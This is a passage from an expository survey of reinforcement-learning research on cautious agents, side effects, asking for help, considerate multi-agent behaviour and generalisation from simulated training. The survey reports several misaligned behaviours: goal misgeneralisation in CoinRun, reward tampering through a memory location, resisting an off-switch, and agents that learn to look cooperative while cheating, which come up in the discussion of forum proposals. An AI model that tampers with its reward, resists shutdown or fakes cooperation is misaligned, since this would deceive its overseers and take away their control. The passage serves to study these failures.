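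Little of this caution is emergent. The agent lost 10 points for every step in a hazard, the hazards were the same in every task, and the agent had range-finders that detected them. These are ideal conditions for the learned impact regulariser that Amodei and colleagues proposed, which keeps lessons about danger separate from lessons about the task. The experiment supports that separation, but it doesn't show how the instinct network would respond to a kind of hazard that the agent had never been penalised for.

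In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that knows the reward but is uncertain about the consequences of its actions. Their method, CARL, trains an ensemble to predict what will happen next in many simulated environments that respond differently to the agent, for example because the cars have different widths. The agent cannot observe its car's width, so the predictions have to cover the whole range. In a new and dangerous environment, the agent uses these predictions to plan cautiously and updates them as it learns how the new car behaves.

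CARL has two versions. One uses only the reward and scores a plan by the worse half of its predicted outcomes. The other also uses labels that mark every training state as safe or catastrophic, and subtracts a penalty for the plan's predicted chance of catastrophe.

Zhang and colleagues trained the version with labelled examples of catastrophe on cars up to 0.1 units wide and tested it on one twice that width. It slowed down, swung wide and was the only method that got round the corner. The version without labels helped when the agent had to balance an unusually long pole, but it failed to get the widest car round the corner. On a simulated running robot with a disabled foot, it earned a reward of about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for a baseline agent that took no special care and about 1,400 for the labelled version. With a robotic hand turning two balls, it dropped them more often than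 the baseline did, although the reward function already carried a large penalty for dropping one. Varied training and pessimism about reward alone were not enough in three of the four settings, and the version with labels was more reliably cautious.

### Things that cause no doubt

A method that relies on uncertainty fails when the agent is confident and wrong. In the digit experiments, when the cautious agent didn't ask for help with a letter, it was usually one like o, s or z, which look like 0, 5 and 2. The networks had the same design and training data, so they made the same mistake, and adding more of them would not have helped.

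Objects that appear in training but don't affect the reward are a more serious problem for restraint. If the robot never lost points for breaking vases in training, every network in its ensemble will treat vases as unimportant. Inverse reward design fails in the same way. If vases stood in Alice's training world and her reward function sent the robot through them, the robot takes this as evidence that she doesn't mind. Both methods protect against things the designer never encountered, such as the lava, but offer little protection for things she saw every day and forgot to mention.

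An agent can also be too uncertain about its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. In a house where almost everything is unfamiliar, nearly any action will score badly under some plausible reward function.

The agent's behaviour can then depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose that three sampled reward functions rate crossing an unfamiliar carpet 9 points better, 8 points better and 1 point worse than staying put. If staying put always counts as 0, crossing has a worst case of −1, so the robot stays. If crossing always counts as 0, staying has a worst case of −9, so the robot crosses, even though the preferences are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Typical behaviour in the training world worked best, probably because the test worlds were similar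 to the training world, and they expected the right choice to vary from case to case. In the digit task, the reference point was the steady 0.25 points for help. Caution disappeared in that task when the networks had too little data to learn it.

### Asking for help

Both papers treat asking a person as a natural response to doubt. There is a theoretical reason an agent may have no alternative. Suppose it faces two unfamiliar one-way doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here, because the agent can find out which door is which only by going through one.

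*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that access to a mentor can solve this problem. At any step, the agent may ask what the mentor would do. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases. Under this and some standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both fall towards zero over time. For example, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million.

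The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. With n = 10, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. The agent is also only as careful as its mentor, since the proof compares the two.

In practice, the hard part is knowing when to ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, the game where an agent can learn to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's results, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask for it did so only after the agent had already made a mistake. That internal state seemed not to represent the coin.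 An agent can't notice that a coin is in an odd place if its network doesn't represent coins, and a robot trained in rooms where vases never affected the score may also fail to notice vases.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert. The 19 test environments included grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent first masters its training tasks alone. It then faces changed tasks, where at each step it can hand control to the expert for a penalty or take control back. No method performed best in more than 3 environments. Handing over control at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods that measured the agent's confidence in its next action generally worked better than one that detected unfamiliar inputs.

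To see how much improvement was possible, Danesh and colleagues also trained a policy for handing over control with access to the expert and the changed tasks, which the other methods did not have. It did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. This suggests that agents can at least partly learn when to ask for help, but these agents had no chance to learn this because they had never needed help in training. A designer could include unfamiliar situations and a helper in training, though the agent would still have to recognise new kinds of trouble later.

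The experts in this benchmark were programs that took over immediately, for a fixed penalty. A robot that finds a dust sheet in the hallway at three in the morning may have nobody to call. It then needs some other careful action, such as waiting until somebody comes, provided that waiting is safe.

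## Watching, helping and leaving alone other agents

A robot with nobody to ask may still be able to learn by watching someone who knows what to do. This gives it a reason not to disturb that person, since it learns nothing useful from an expert who has been interrupted. Designers who put other agents into the training environments can also make those agents' success part of the robot's score, or train the robot separately on how its actions affect them.

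### Learning by watching

Suppose a robot has to find the fuse box in an unfamiliar building, and the caretaker is on her way there. Searching alone loses 8 points, while following her loses 3. Cutting across her path while following her would save 1 point, but she might turn back, and the robot would then have to search alone and lose another 8. If she turns back with probability c, crossing her path loses 2 + 8c points on average, so the robot does better to stay out of her way when c is above 1/8.

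This reason disappears once the robot knows where the fuse box is, because crossing her path then saves a point and loses nothing. Training in many buildings, with many things to find, would make the habit more general. But the robot could still learn to be careful only around people who know something it doesn't.

Agents don't automatically learn to watch others, either. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues studied this in *Learning Social Learning* (2020), using a grid world called Goal Cycle. Its three goal tiles look the same and change position every episode. An agent earns 1 point for the first goal it reaches and for each further goal it visits in the right order, but loses 1.5 points for a wrong one. The tiles don't show the order, so guessing the second goal loses 0.25 points on average. However, an agent that learned from its guess could then score for the rest of the episode.

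Expert agents moved around the same grid, collecting their own rewards. They gained nothing by teaching, and a novice could see them only when they were nearby. Each agent turned from red towards blue as it collected rewards and went back to red after a mistake, so its colour showed how well it was doing.

Novices trained with the standard algorithm PPO gained nothing from having experts around. In every run they learned to stop after the first goal, just as agents that trained alone did. Ndousse and colleagues traced the failure to the way such algorithms update the policy:

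Σ Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Rₜ is the total reward that follows step t, and the ∇ term is the change to the network that would make action aₜ more likely in situation sₜ. If a novice gets no reward in an episode, every Rₜ is zero and the update leaves the network unchanged, even if the novice saw an expert open a door that the novice has never got through.

The remedy was to also train the network to predict the agent's next view from its current view and its action. Experts are part of the view, so predicting it well requires some knowledge of what they do, even in an episode without reward. In four of five runs, novices trained this way outscored the experts they had trained with. Agents trained on the same prediction task without experts around still stopped after one goal. When the experts were less skilled, the novices still did better than agents trained alone, but outscored the experts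 in only one of five runs.

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the agents, without further training, to a version with four goals and to a larger grid divided into four rooms, both with new experts. The agents that had learned to watch did better in both than agents trained alone, and better than the experts from the original game, which kept visiting the four goals in the wrong order. These comparisons use the best three of five runs, so they show what successful training can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

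One agent that always trained with experts came to depend on them after about 500,000 episodes, following them when they were present and avoiding exploration when they were not. This was a kind of caution learned from the penalty for wrong goals, not from any concern for the experts. When the researchers left the agent alone in three-quarters of training episodes, it learned to manage without experts and to use them when they were present.

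The scores show that novices learned from the experts, but they don't show whether the novices kept out of the experts' way. The novices also had little reason to displace an expert, because visiting a goal does not use it up.

In this experiment, the network practised prediction during training, but the agent earned no reward for it and so had no reason to make the experts easier to predict. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions would have such a reason. If a person is equally likely to enter any of eight rooms, the agent's best guess is right one time in eight, but if the agent locks her in one room, it can predict her location every time. Designers could instead reward the agent for improving its predictions, which would make locking her in less useful because the agent would soon have nothing new to learn. But the agent might then provoke her to see what she does.

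### Adding other people's rewards to the agent's own

To protect people the agent has nothing left to learn from, the score has to include what happens to them. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, trained an agent on the following reward for the step that ends its task:

r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Each V is a guess at the total reward someone else could expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. On earlier steps, the agent receives only the α₁ part. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients, and an agent with α₂ set to zero ignores everyone else.

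The formula resembles the future-task bonus of Krakovna and colleagues, but that bonus depends on what the agent itself could do next. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated kitchen where one cook follows another and every action loses a point. Their version of the bonus left out the imaginary second agent. Each cell below lists the extra steps the agent took, then the extra steps the next cook needed.

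| Agent | Salad | Peanuts | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the next cook | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| Imagines doing the next task itself | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Counts the next cook's reward | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, an agent that ignored the next cook left the fridge open, which spoiled the remaining food. The other two agents took one step to close it. In the peanut test, the next cook had an allergy, so the kitchen needed disinfecting, which takes two steps. The agent that imagined itself as the next cook had no allergy, so it only cleaned the kitchen, which takes one step. In the salt test, the same agent was tall, so it put the salt on a high shelf, where a shorter cook needed an extra step to reach it.

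Without being asked, the agent in the cookie test turned on an oven it was not using, which saved the next cook two steps of preheating. In a real kitchen, the next cook might not come, so an agent that values other people's rewards can overreach as well as help. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the agent's starting state. An agent trained this way loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off.

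One test shows how an agent's reward affects the way it treats others. Six agents enter through different doors, one at a time, to play with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. If its reward counts the others' average return, it leaves the doll near the majority. If its reward counts only the worst-off agent, it places the doll to shorten the longest walk any of them must make. If its reward only penalises making others worse off, it leaves the doll where it was, since moving it would lengthen the walk for one of them. An agent that considers only its own future tasks leaves the doll by its own door, and one with no added reward takes the doll away with it.

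### How much to care

The same paper includes a test much like the storeroom key. Two agents, one after the other, need the only key to a factory where they make boxes. With α₂ at zero, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second can't make a box. With α₂ slightly above zero, the first agent returns the key on its way out, at little or no loss to itself. At higher values, it also carries materials to the factory for the second agent, but loses so much reward by doing this that the average for the two falls.

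In another test, the agent has to leave a mail-room key in one of three places. Five others might need it, and the added reward is α₂ times the share of them who can reach it. Two of the five can reach the nearest place, four can reach the next, and all five can reach the farthest. The agent uses the nearest place when α₂ = 1. When α₂ = 5, it uses the next place, because giving two more people access adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 points, equivalent to two steps of walking. When α₂ = 25, it uses the farthest place, because giving the fifth person access adds 5 points.

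A high coefficient can also lead to interference. Suppose a garden's owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. An agent with no concern for the owner takes the short way through the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 walks round it. An agent with a coefficient of 10 builds a fence to keep out the next passer-by. It loses 50 points by doing so, but it counts each trespass as a loss of 200. The passer-by then has to take the longer way, and the agent gives the passer-by's reward a weight of only 1.

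The designer has to supply the value functions and their probabilities, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong ones could make the agent harmful. People's rewards may be on different scales, so a coefficient of 1 need not mean equal concern. The agent may avoid finishing its task to escape the final penalty, though the researchers proved that it will finish if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and finishing is possible. The other agents in their experiments acted only after the learner had finished, so these results do not show how it would behave with people moving around it.

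### Giving others more choice

Sometimes a designer doesn't know what the other agents want. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to increase the number of states another agent, the leader, could reach. They reasoned that most goals are easier to achieve with more options, which is the argument behind the power theorems applied to somebody else. Their simplest measure, discrete choice, counts the different states the leader might be in after n steps. A second measure also takes the probabilities into account:

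−Σ p(s′) · log p(s′)

Here p(s′) is the probability that the leader will be in state s′ after n steps. The formula gives the entropy, which is zero if the leader can end up in only one state and largest if many states are equally likely. It is 1 bit for two equally likely states and 2 bits for four. Immediate choice, the measure that takes the least computation, uses only the leader's next action. These measures are similar to the empowerment used by Yang and colleagues, but a helper can in principle estimate them by watching the leader, without a simulator.

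Franzmeyer and colleagues used three environments. One was a small grid in which the leader's goal was to get an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, although they received no reward for the apple. In another layout, the apple lay at the end of a corridor that the helper could block. The far-sighted helpers kept clear of the corridor, but some with a short look-ahead stood in the entrance because the corridor offered the leader few choices, and so kept the leader from its only goal.

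The next environment was a foraging game in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader collected about as much with a helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice as with one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, pursuers caught the leader less often when three helpers were rewarded for the leader's choice than when the helpers were absent, moved at random or were trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the helpers learned better from a measure that changed at every step than from an occasional penalty when a pursuer caught the leader. The helpers' reward did not include the pursuers' choices, so the helpers had no incentive to preserve them.

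In the foraging and tag games, the program calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, which nobody could do with a person. The measure also doesn't distinguish freedom from indecision. Someone who walks straight to an open door because she wants to leave has an immediate choice close to zero, and her score would rise if the helper made her hesitate.

### Working side by side

A household robot usually does its own job while people do theirs. Rother, Weisswange and Peters call this coexistence in *Disentangling Interaction using Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents share space or equipment but not necessarily a goal, and each can in principle succeed. Their example is a robot making a sandwich for one person while another starts cooking.

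Their method, published in 2023, trains two sets of policies. Task policies do the robot's own jobs. Interaction policies learn how to help somebody else with a job, by practising with copies of the task policies as partners. Rother, Herbert and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy based blending of policies for multi-agent coexistence*, developed the method further. In their version, the reward for an interaction policy is the action's impact on the other agent j:

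I(s, a) = r_j + V_j(s′) − V_j(s)

This is the reward that j receives on the current step, plus the change in the reward j can expect afterwards. The robot estimates V_j from what it learned when it practised j's job itself. Keeping the two sets of policies separate greatly reduces the training needed. With 35 possible jobs and five agents, training one network for each combination would require 35⁵ networks, or about 52.5 million, while the 2023 method needed 70.

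When the robot is at work, it blends the two kinds of policy. The weight on its task policy is

w = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the task policy's choice of action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the task calls for one particular action, H is 0 and the task policy decides alone. If every action is equally good for the task, H is 1 and the interaction policy decides. In between, the program multiplies the probabilities from the two policies, after raising the task policy's to the power w and the interaction policy's to the power 1 − w.

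For example, suppose a robot can move in four directions. Left and straight ahead are equally good for its task, and the other two are useless. H is then 0.5, and so is w. If the caretaker is standing on the left, and the interaction policy therefore gives straight ahead a probability of 0.7 and left 0.1, the blended policy goes straight ahead about 73% of the time.

This makes the robot considerate mainly when doing so barely hinders its own task. If the only quick way to the door runs past the caretaker's ladder, the task policy gives that route nearly all the probability, and the interaction policy has almost no influence. In the 2023 cooking test, the robot had a carrot that another cook needed, but handed it over only after finishing its own dish, when its task policy no longer favored any action. The other cook finished far more often than with a robot that ignored it, and the robot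 finished its own dish 4% less often. In a navigation test where the agents' goals conflicted, giving both policies equal weight was worse because the robot never reached its own target.

In the 2023 tests, the robot received the other agents' goals as input. In 2025, Rother and colleagues added a network that infers these goals from the last three states of the world. The network was least accurate at the start of an episode, so the robot could miss early chances to help. In the cooking test, though, giving the robot the true goals improved the results only slightly. The blended policies did much better in that test than an agent trained on everyone's combined reward. In a foraging game where all the agents shared one goal, the blended policies did worse than both an agent trained that way and a method designed for teamwork.

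Every partner in these tests was a program, and the robot had practised every task it might face. A cook following an unfamiliar recipe would be harder to work with, because the network can only assign probability to recipes it was trained on. An interaction policy for making soup is also narrower than a general habit of keeping out of people's way.

### A helper trained on many simulated users

One proposal on an alignment research forum is to train a helper with many simulated users who want different things. The helper isn't told what a user wants and has to find out by watching or interacting. Its score depends on how well its actions serve that user. Careless damage during the learning phase lowers the score, because the user would object. One commenter thought this training might well produce caution, low impact and a habit of observing other agents without harming them.

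The score uses the user's initial values. Suppose a user wants tea, worth 10 points to her, and the helper finds it easier to talk her into wanting water. If the program scored the result by her final values, the water would earn 10 points. By her initial values it earns nothing, so the helper has no reason to change her mind.

The proposer hoped that this would also solve the off-switch problem. A robot making tea would not press its own off-switch, because the user wants tea. It would not fight her for the switch either, because she would hate that more than going without tea. This works only if the robot has learned that she wants to be able to stop it. The simulated users would therefore need to want this too, and would sometimes have to stop a helper that was sure it was right.

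Commenters raised several objections:

- People make mistakes about their own interests. A helper trained on users who simply do what they want will conclude that a smoker who is trying to quit wants to go on smoking and complain about it. The training would have to include users with unwanted habits, and teach the helper to interpret people as they would wish. The proposer replied that a capable helper could treat the smoker as wanting both relief from cravings and good health, but conceded that a weaker one might just keep the smoker smoking.
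- The simulated users may be poor copies of people, and the helper may learn odd lessons from them that don't apply to anyone real. The proposer accepted this as a good point.
- Some actions become possible only after training. Imagine that the computer stores the user's final score in a particular memory location. A helper that wants the user to do well and a helper that wants a high number in that location behave identically until one of them gains access to the memory.
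- Rewarding the helper directly for predicting people might lead it to simulate them in all sorts of situations, most of them horrible. The proposer had meant the score to depend on serving the user's values as well, but the commenter thought that any direct reward for prediction would still divert some effort to this.

The proposer answered that tampering with the memory location would earn nothing under the intended score, just as a program trained to play Go has no reason to draw smiley faces on the board. The commenter replied that what matters is how the helper will actually behave, and that a helper with no experience of tampering has to extrapolate. This seems right, and the robot that aims for "no recorded breakages" has the same problem. The proposer agreed that extrapolation was a risk and suggested including milder forms of tampering in training. For instance, if a user enjoys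 rolling a rock up a hill, the helper should lose points for vibrating the rock at the top so that it keeps "arriving".

Another commenter asked what would guide the helper after training, since the real world has no built-in score. The proposer suggested that the helper's learned model of human values could provide one. The commenter objected that a powerful system would then improve itself against a fixed and faulty model. This objection is weaker for a helper that stops learning after training and is only meant to be careful, but such a helper would depend entirely on what the simulated users had taught it.

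### Agents of unequal ability

*Half-baked alignment idea*, another forum post, proposes a way that a very capable agent might learn to respect weaker ones. Agents that vary enormously in intelligence are trained together, so that almost every agent can expect to meet a much smarter one. Food is plentiful but takes several agents to obtain. The environment favours tit-for-tat (cooperating at first, then treating others as they have treated you) with an added bias towards cooperation. Weaker agents can also gang up on a stronger one. The hope is that an agent will treat weaker agents well because it wants stronger ones to treat it well.

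In the simplest version of this bargain, an agent loses 1 point now by being considerate to a weaker agent. With probability p, a stronger agent arrives later, checks how the first one behaved, and gives it help worth 20 points only if it was considerate. Being considerate is then worthwhile when p is above 0.05. But if an agent leaves training and learns that it is the strongest one around, p falls towards zero and it no longer has this reason to be considerate. A commenter made a similar objection, that the agent would notice it could do well without cooperating with people. The person who posted the idea suggested training a fixed "conscience" in this environment and letting it set goals for a separate system that keeps learning. A fixed conscience wouldn't revise p, although it might still misjudge a world unlike the one it was trained in.

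Commenters also pointed out that agents could learn to look cooperative while doing little, and that each new way of cheating would work until the others learned to detect it. The reply was that real altruism is hard to fake, so agents that have some of it tend to do better. Tit-for-tat also copes badly with misunderstandings, because an agent that mistakes a friendly pat on the back for an attack will retaliate.

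It is also unclear who counts as an agent. An AI whose standing depends on the approval of other agents could build a swarm of simple programs that always approve of it, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might regard people as people regard ants. The person who posted the idea later proposed protecting people more directly, by making some simulated agents impossible to copy, as humans are, and taking points from every agent whenever one of these came to harm. This puts a penalty for harming people back into the reward function by hand, and an agent that had met only simulated people would still have to recognise that real people belong in the protected group.

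## How far behaviour learned in many simulated worlds carries over

An agent that learns in simulation to be considerate to people or to avoid breaking vases may not do so in the real world. Most measurements of how far trained behaviour carries over come from video games, because a program can generate as many new levels as researchers want.

### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to find out how many levels an agent must practise on before it can cope with new ones. A program generates each level. The agent starts at the far left and earns reward only by reaching the coin at the far right. Touching any obstacle in between ends the level.

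Each agent trained on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels, except one that got a new level in every episode. All of them were then tested on levels they had not seen. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels repeated them more often. The table gives some of the results for the better of two networks.

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
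| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| A new one every episode | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, the agent solved almost all of them but failed a third of new ones. The gap between trained and new levels nearly closed when it trained on 4,000. The number of levels needed depended on the network and the game. A smaller network still failed about one in eight new levels after training on 16,000. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes.

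*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, the levels came in the same order every time, and an agent that failed had to start again from the first. Agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the games.

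All the new levels in these tests came from the same generator as the training levels. An agent trained in 10,000 rooms from one program will probably cope with another room from that program, but this is weak evidence that it would cope in a real house.

The CoinRun agents learned to avoid obstacles, one kind of caution that carried over to new levels. They lost the coin if they hit an obstacle, so every training level reinforced the habit. In SafeLife, agents earned no task reward for sparing the green patterns, and their side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

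### Keeping the skill and losing the aim

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels, which should be plenty by the standard of the earlier experiments. In every level, the coin was next to the wall at the end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, the same mistake described earlier.

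They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skills while pursuing the wrong goal can use them to bring about far worse results. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ. The second runs over "devices" d, fixed rules for reacting to whatever the agent sees. η is the prior probability of each R or d. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. Pursuit of some goal then explains the path better than fixed reactions do, but the goal is not the intended one.

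Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. The probability of goal pursuit was above 99.9% for paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The sums quickly become too large to compute in bigger games, so in CoinRun they had to judge the agent's goal by watching what it did. The definition concerns only behaviour and, unlike Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

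The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and larger shares reduced it further. It makes sense that so few levels have such a large effect, because only they reward heading for the coin more than heading for the end of the level. In the other 98%, both earn the same reward.

Having 2% of training rooms teach restraint may not be enough. The coin-seeking agent loses nothing by heading for the coin on levels where it is at the end. But the robot loses 2 points in every room by going round a vase, and in the earlier example this was worthwhile only if more than one room in ten brought a later task that needed the vase.

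Varying the training environment can also fail when the variation is too small. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward in training was always a yellow line, so the agent had no way to learn whether colour or shape mattered. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it took the gem 89% of the time.

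In these experiments, variety helped along the dimensions that the designers varied. Agents trained on thousands of layouts learned to cope with new layouts, but not with a change in the coin's position, which had stayed the same throughout training.

Langosco and colleagues also tested a game relevant to the storeroom key example, in which an agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, and the agent learned to collect them. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them and the delay reduced its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was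 already holding.

Two parts of the same agent can learn different wrong goals. PPO, the algorithm in these experiments, trains the policy together with a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and it did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. But when the researchers made it possible to pass through the wall, the agent did so in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, but the policy had learned to keep moving right, so inspecting the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

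A change that would normally improve generalisation can make matters worse if an agent has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one learned model of what its actions do and another of how much reward they bring. If the reward model is biased, improving the agent's model of what its actions do makes it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

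### Seven hundred thousand games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, varied the goals as well as the layouts. Their environment, XLand, consists of simulated 3D worlds with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. A goal combines simple statements about whether one thing is near, on, holding or looking at another. For example, an agent may have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The reward on each step is

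r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if statement j of option i is true in state s, and 0 if it is false. The minimum means that every statement in an option must hold, and the maximum means that any one option is enough. The agent therefore earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is met.

With about 200 possible statements, there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games, and worlds of a single size have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The agent trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 11,746 tasks kept out of training, with various other players. It earned at least some reward in 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for a person. It could also play capture the flag, which was not in its training.

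The reward formula has no term for disturbance. Some goals include a "not", such as keeping two cubes apart, so an agent can lose reward by moving an object its goal mentions. It loses nothing by moving any other object, unless doing so gets in the way of its goal. The agent also sees its goal from the start, and the world resets every episode. Under these conditions, even ideal training gives the agent no reason to avoid disturbing things its goal doesn't mention.

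Early in training, agents showed a kind of caution, which Stooke and colleagues trained away. An agent sees its goal but not its reward, so any change it makes could turn a rewarding state into an unrewarding one. This discouraged agents from touching things, and they explored too little to learn. For the first two generations, the researchers therefore rewarded agents for making their goal true, then for making it false again, and so on without a reset. After those two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks, though its scores were still low. This method teaches an agent to reverse its own changes, but only those that affect the goal, and it then rewards the agent for making them again.

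When the agent was stuck, its learned behaviour was closer to the opposite of restraint. In one test, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could never occur in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up. The researchers thought it might have been looking for a hidden ramp, or might have learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it didn't know what to do. In another test, it rearranged three cubes for most of a minute until they happened to satisfy the goal, and then stopped. Training rewards such experimentation because it sometimes works and there is no penalty when an object lands in the wrong place.

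The agent also learned to seek out other players to see what they were doing, whatever its own goal was. If a player held an object relevant to that goal, the agent would tag them, which removed them from the world for three seconds, even if they did not intend to get in its way.

Two further tests gave more encouraging results. Stooke and colleagues took 13 snapshots of the final agent from successive stages of training and had every pair play in 1,000 worlds. In one game, an agent could use either of two equally distant spheres, but the other player was also trying to get one of them. Later snapshots more often chose the sphere that avoided a conflict, even though this didn't raise their average score in that game. The snapshots had never trained against one another, so the habit must have come from other games. This is probably the best evidence from XLand that varied training can produce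 something like restraint.

The other test was a version of the game of chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. Later snapshots cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate the least trained snapshots. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a less capable partner. This is plausible, and if it is right, consideration learned among equals may not extend to weaker agents.

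### Learning by trial and error

DeepMind's next project aimed to teach agents to experiment. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. They added rules to XLand that transform objects. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see the rules and has to discover them.

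AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. After every attempt, the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as quickly as people did. Agents trained on the full pool did better than those trained on a pool of 200 million tasks, especially on the tasks they found hardest.

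In one of the hand-made tasks, putting the wrong pair of objects together makes them disappear. AdA tried combinations, sometimes reached a dead end, and went to the right pair more directly on later attempts. Bauer and colleagues list coping with irreversibility among the skills their tasks demand, but in this environment a change is irreversible only until the next attempt.

The reset strongly affects which behaviour earns more reward. Suppose an agent has five attempts, each worth 10 points, and must guess which of two pairs is right. It can also find out safely beforehand, which loses it 8 points in total.

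| | Average score if it guesses | Score if it finds out safely |
|---|---|---|
| Objects return after each attempt | 45 | 42 |
| A wrong guess destroys them for good | 25 | 42 |

Guessing is better when the world resets after each attempt, because a wrong guess spoils only that attempt, but without resets a wrong guess loses all 50 points, so it is better to find out first. An agent trained with resets, as AdA was, therefore learns to test things by using them up. It would have to unlearn this in a house, where used-up things are not restored.

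AdA's limits again matched the limits of its training. It failed a task that people could do, which required using one object to move another, because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Agents trained with up to 6 attempts per task stopped improving after 13 attempts, but raising the training maximum to 24 let them keep improving for much longer. When AdA trained with a second player, both players always had the same goal, so it never encountered anyone whose different plans it might have disrupted.

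A designer could still borrow these projects' method of choosing tasks. AdA's training program keeps an archive of the tasks on which it estimates the agent can still improve most, and returns to them repeatedly. This worked much better than drawing tasks at random. Such a program would tend to find the rooms where the agent still breaks vases and give it more practice there, but only if breaking a vase lowered the score.

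### Planners and habits

AdA's training produced an agent that itself learns. Hubinger and colleagues, whose toy model suggested that variety favours planning over habit, describe a related case in which the trained network itself runs a search, for instance for good plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and they call the training algorithm the base optimiser because it searches for good network parameters.

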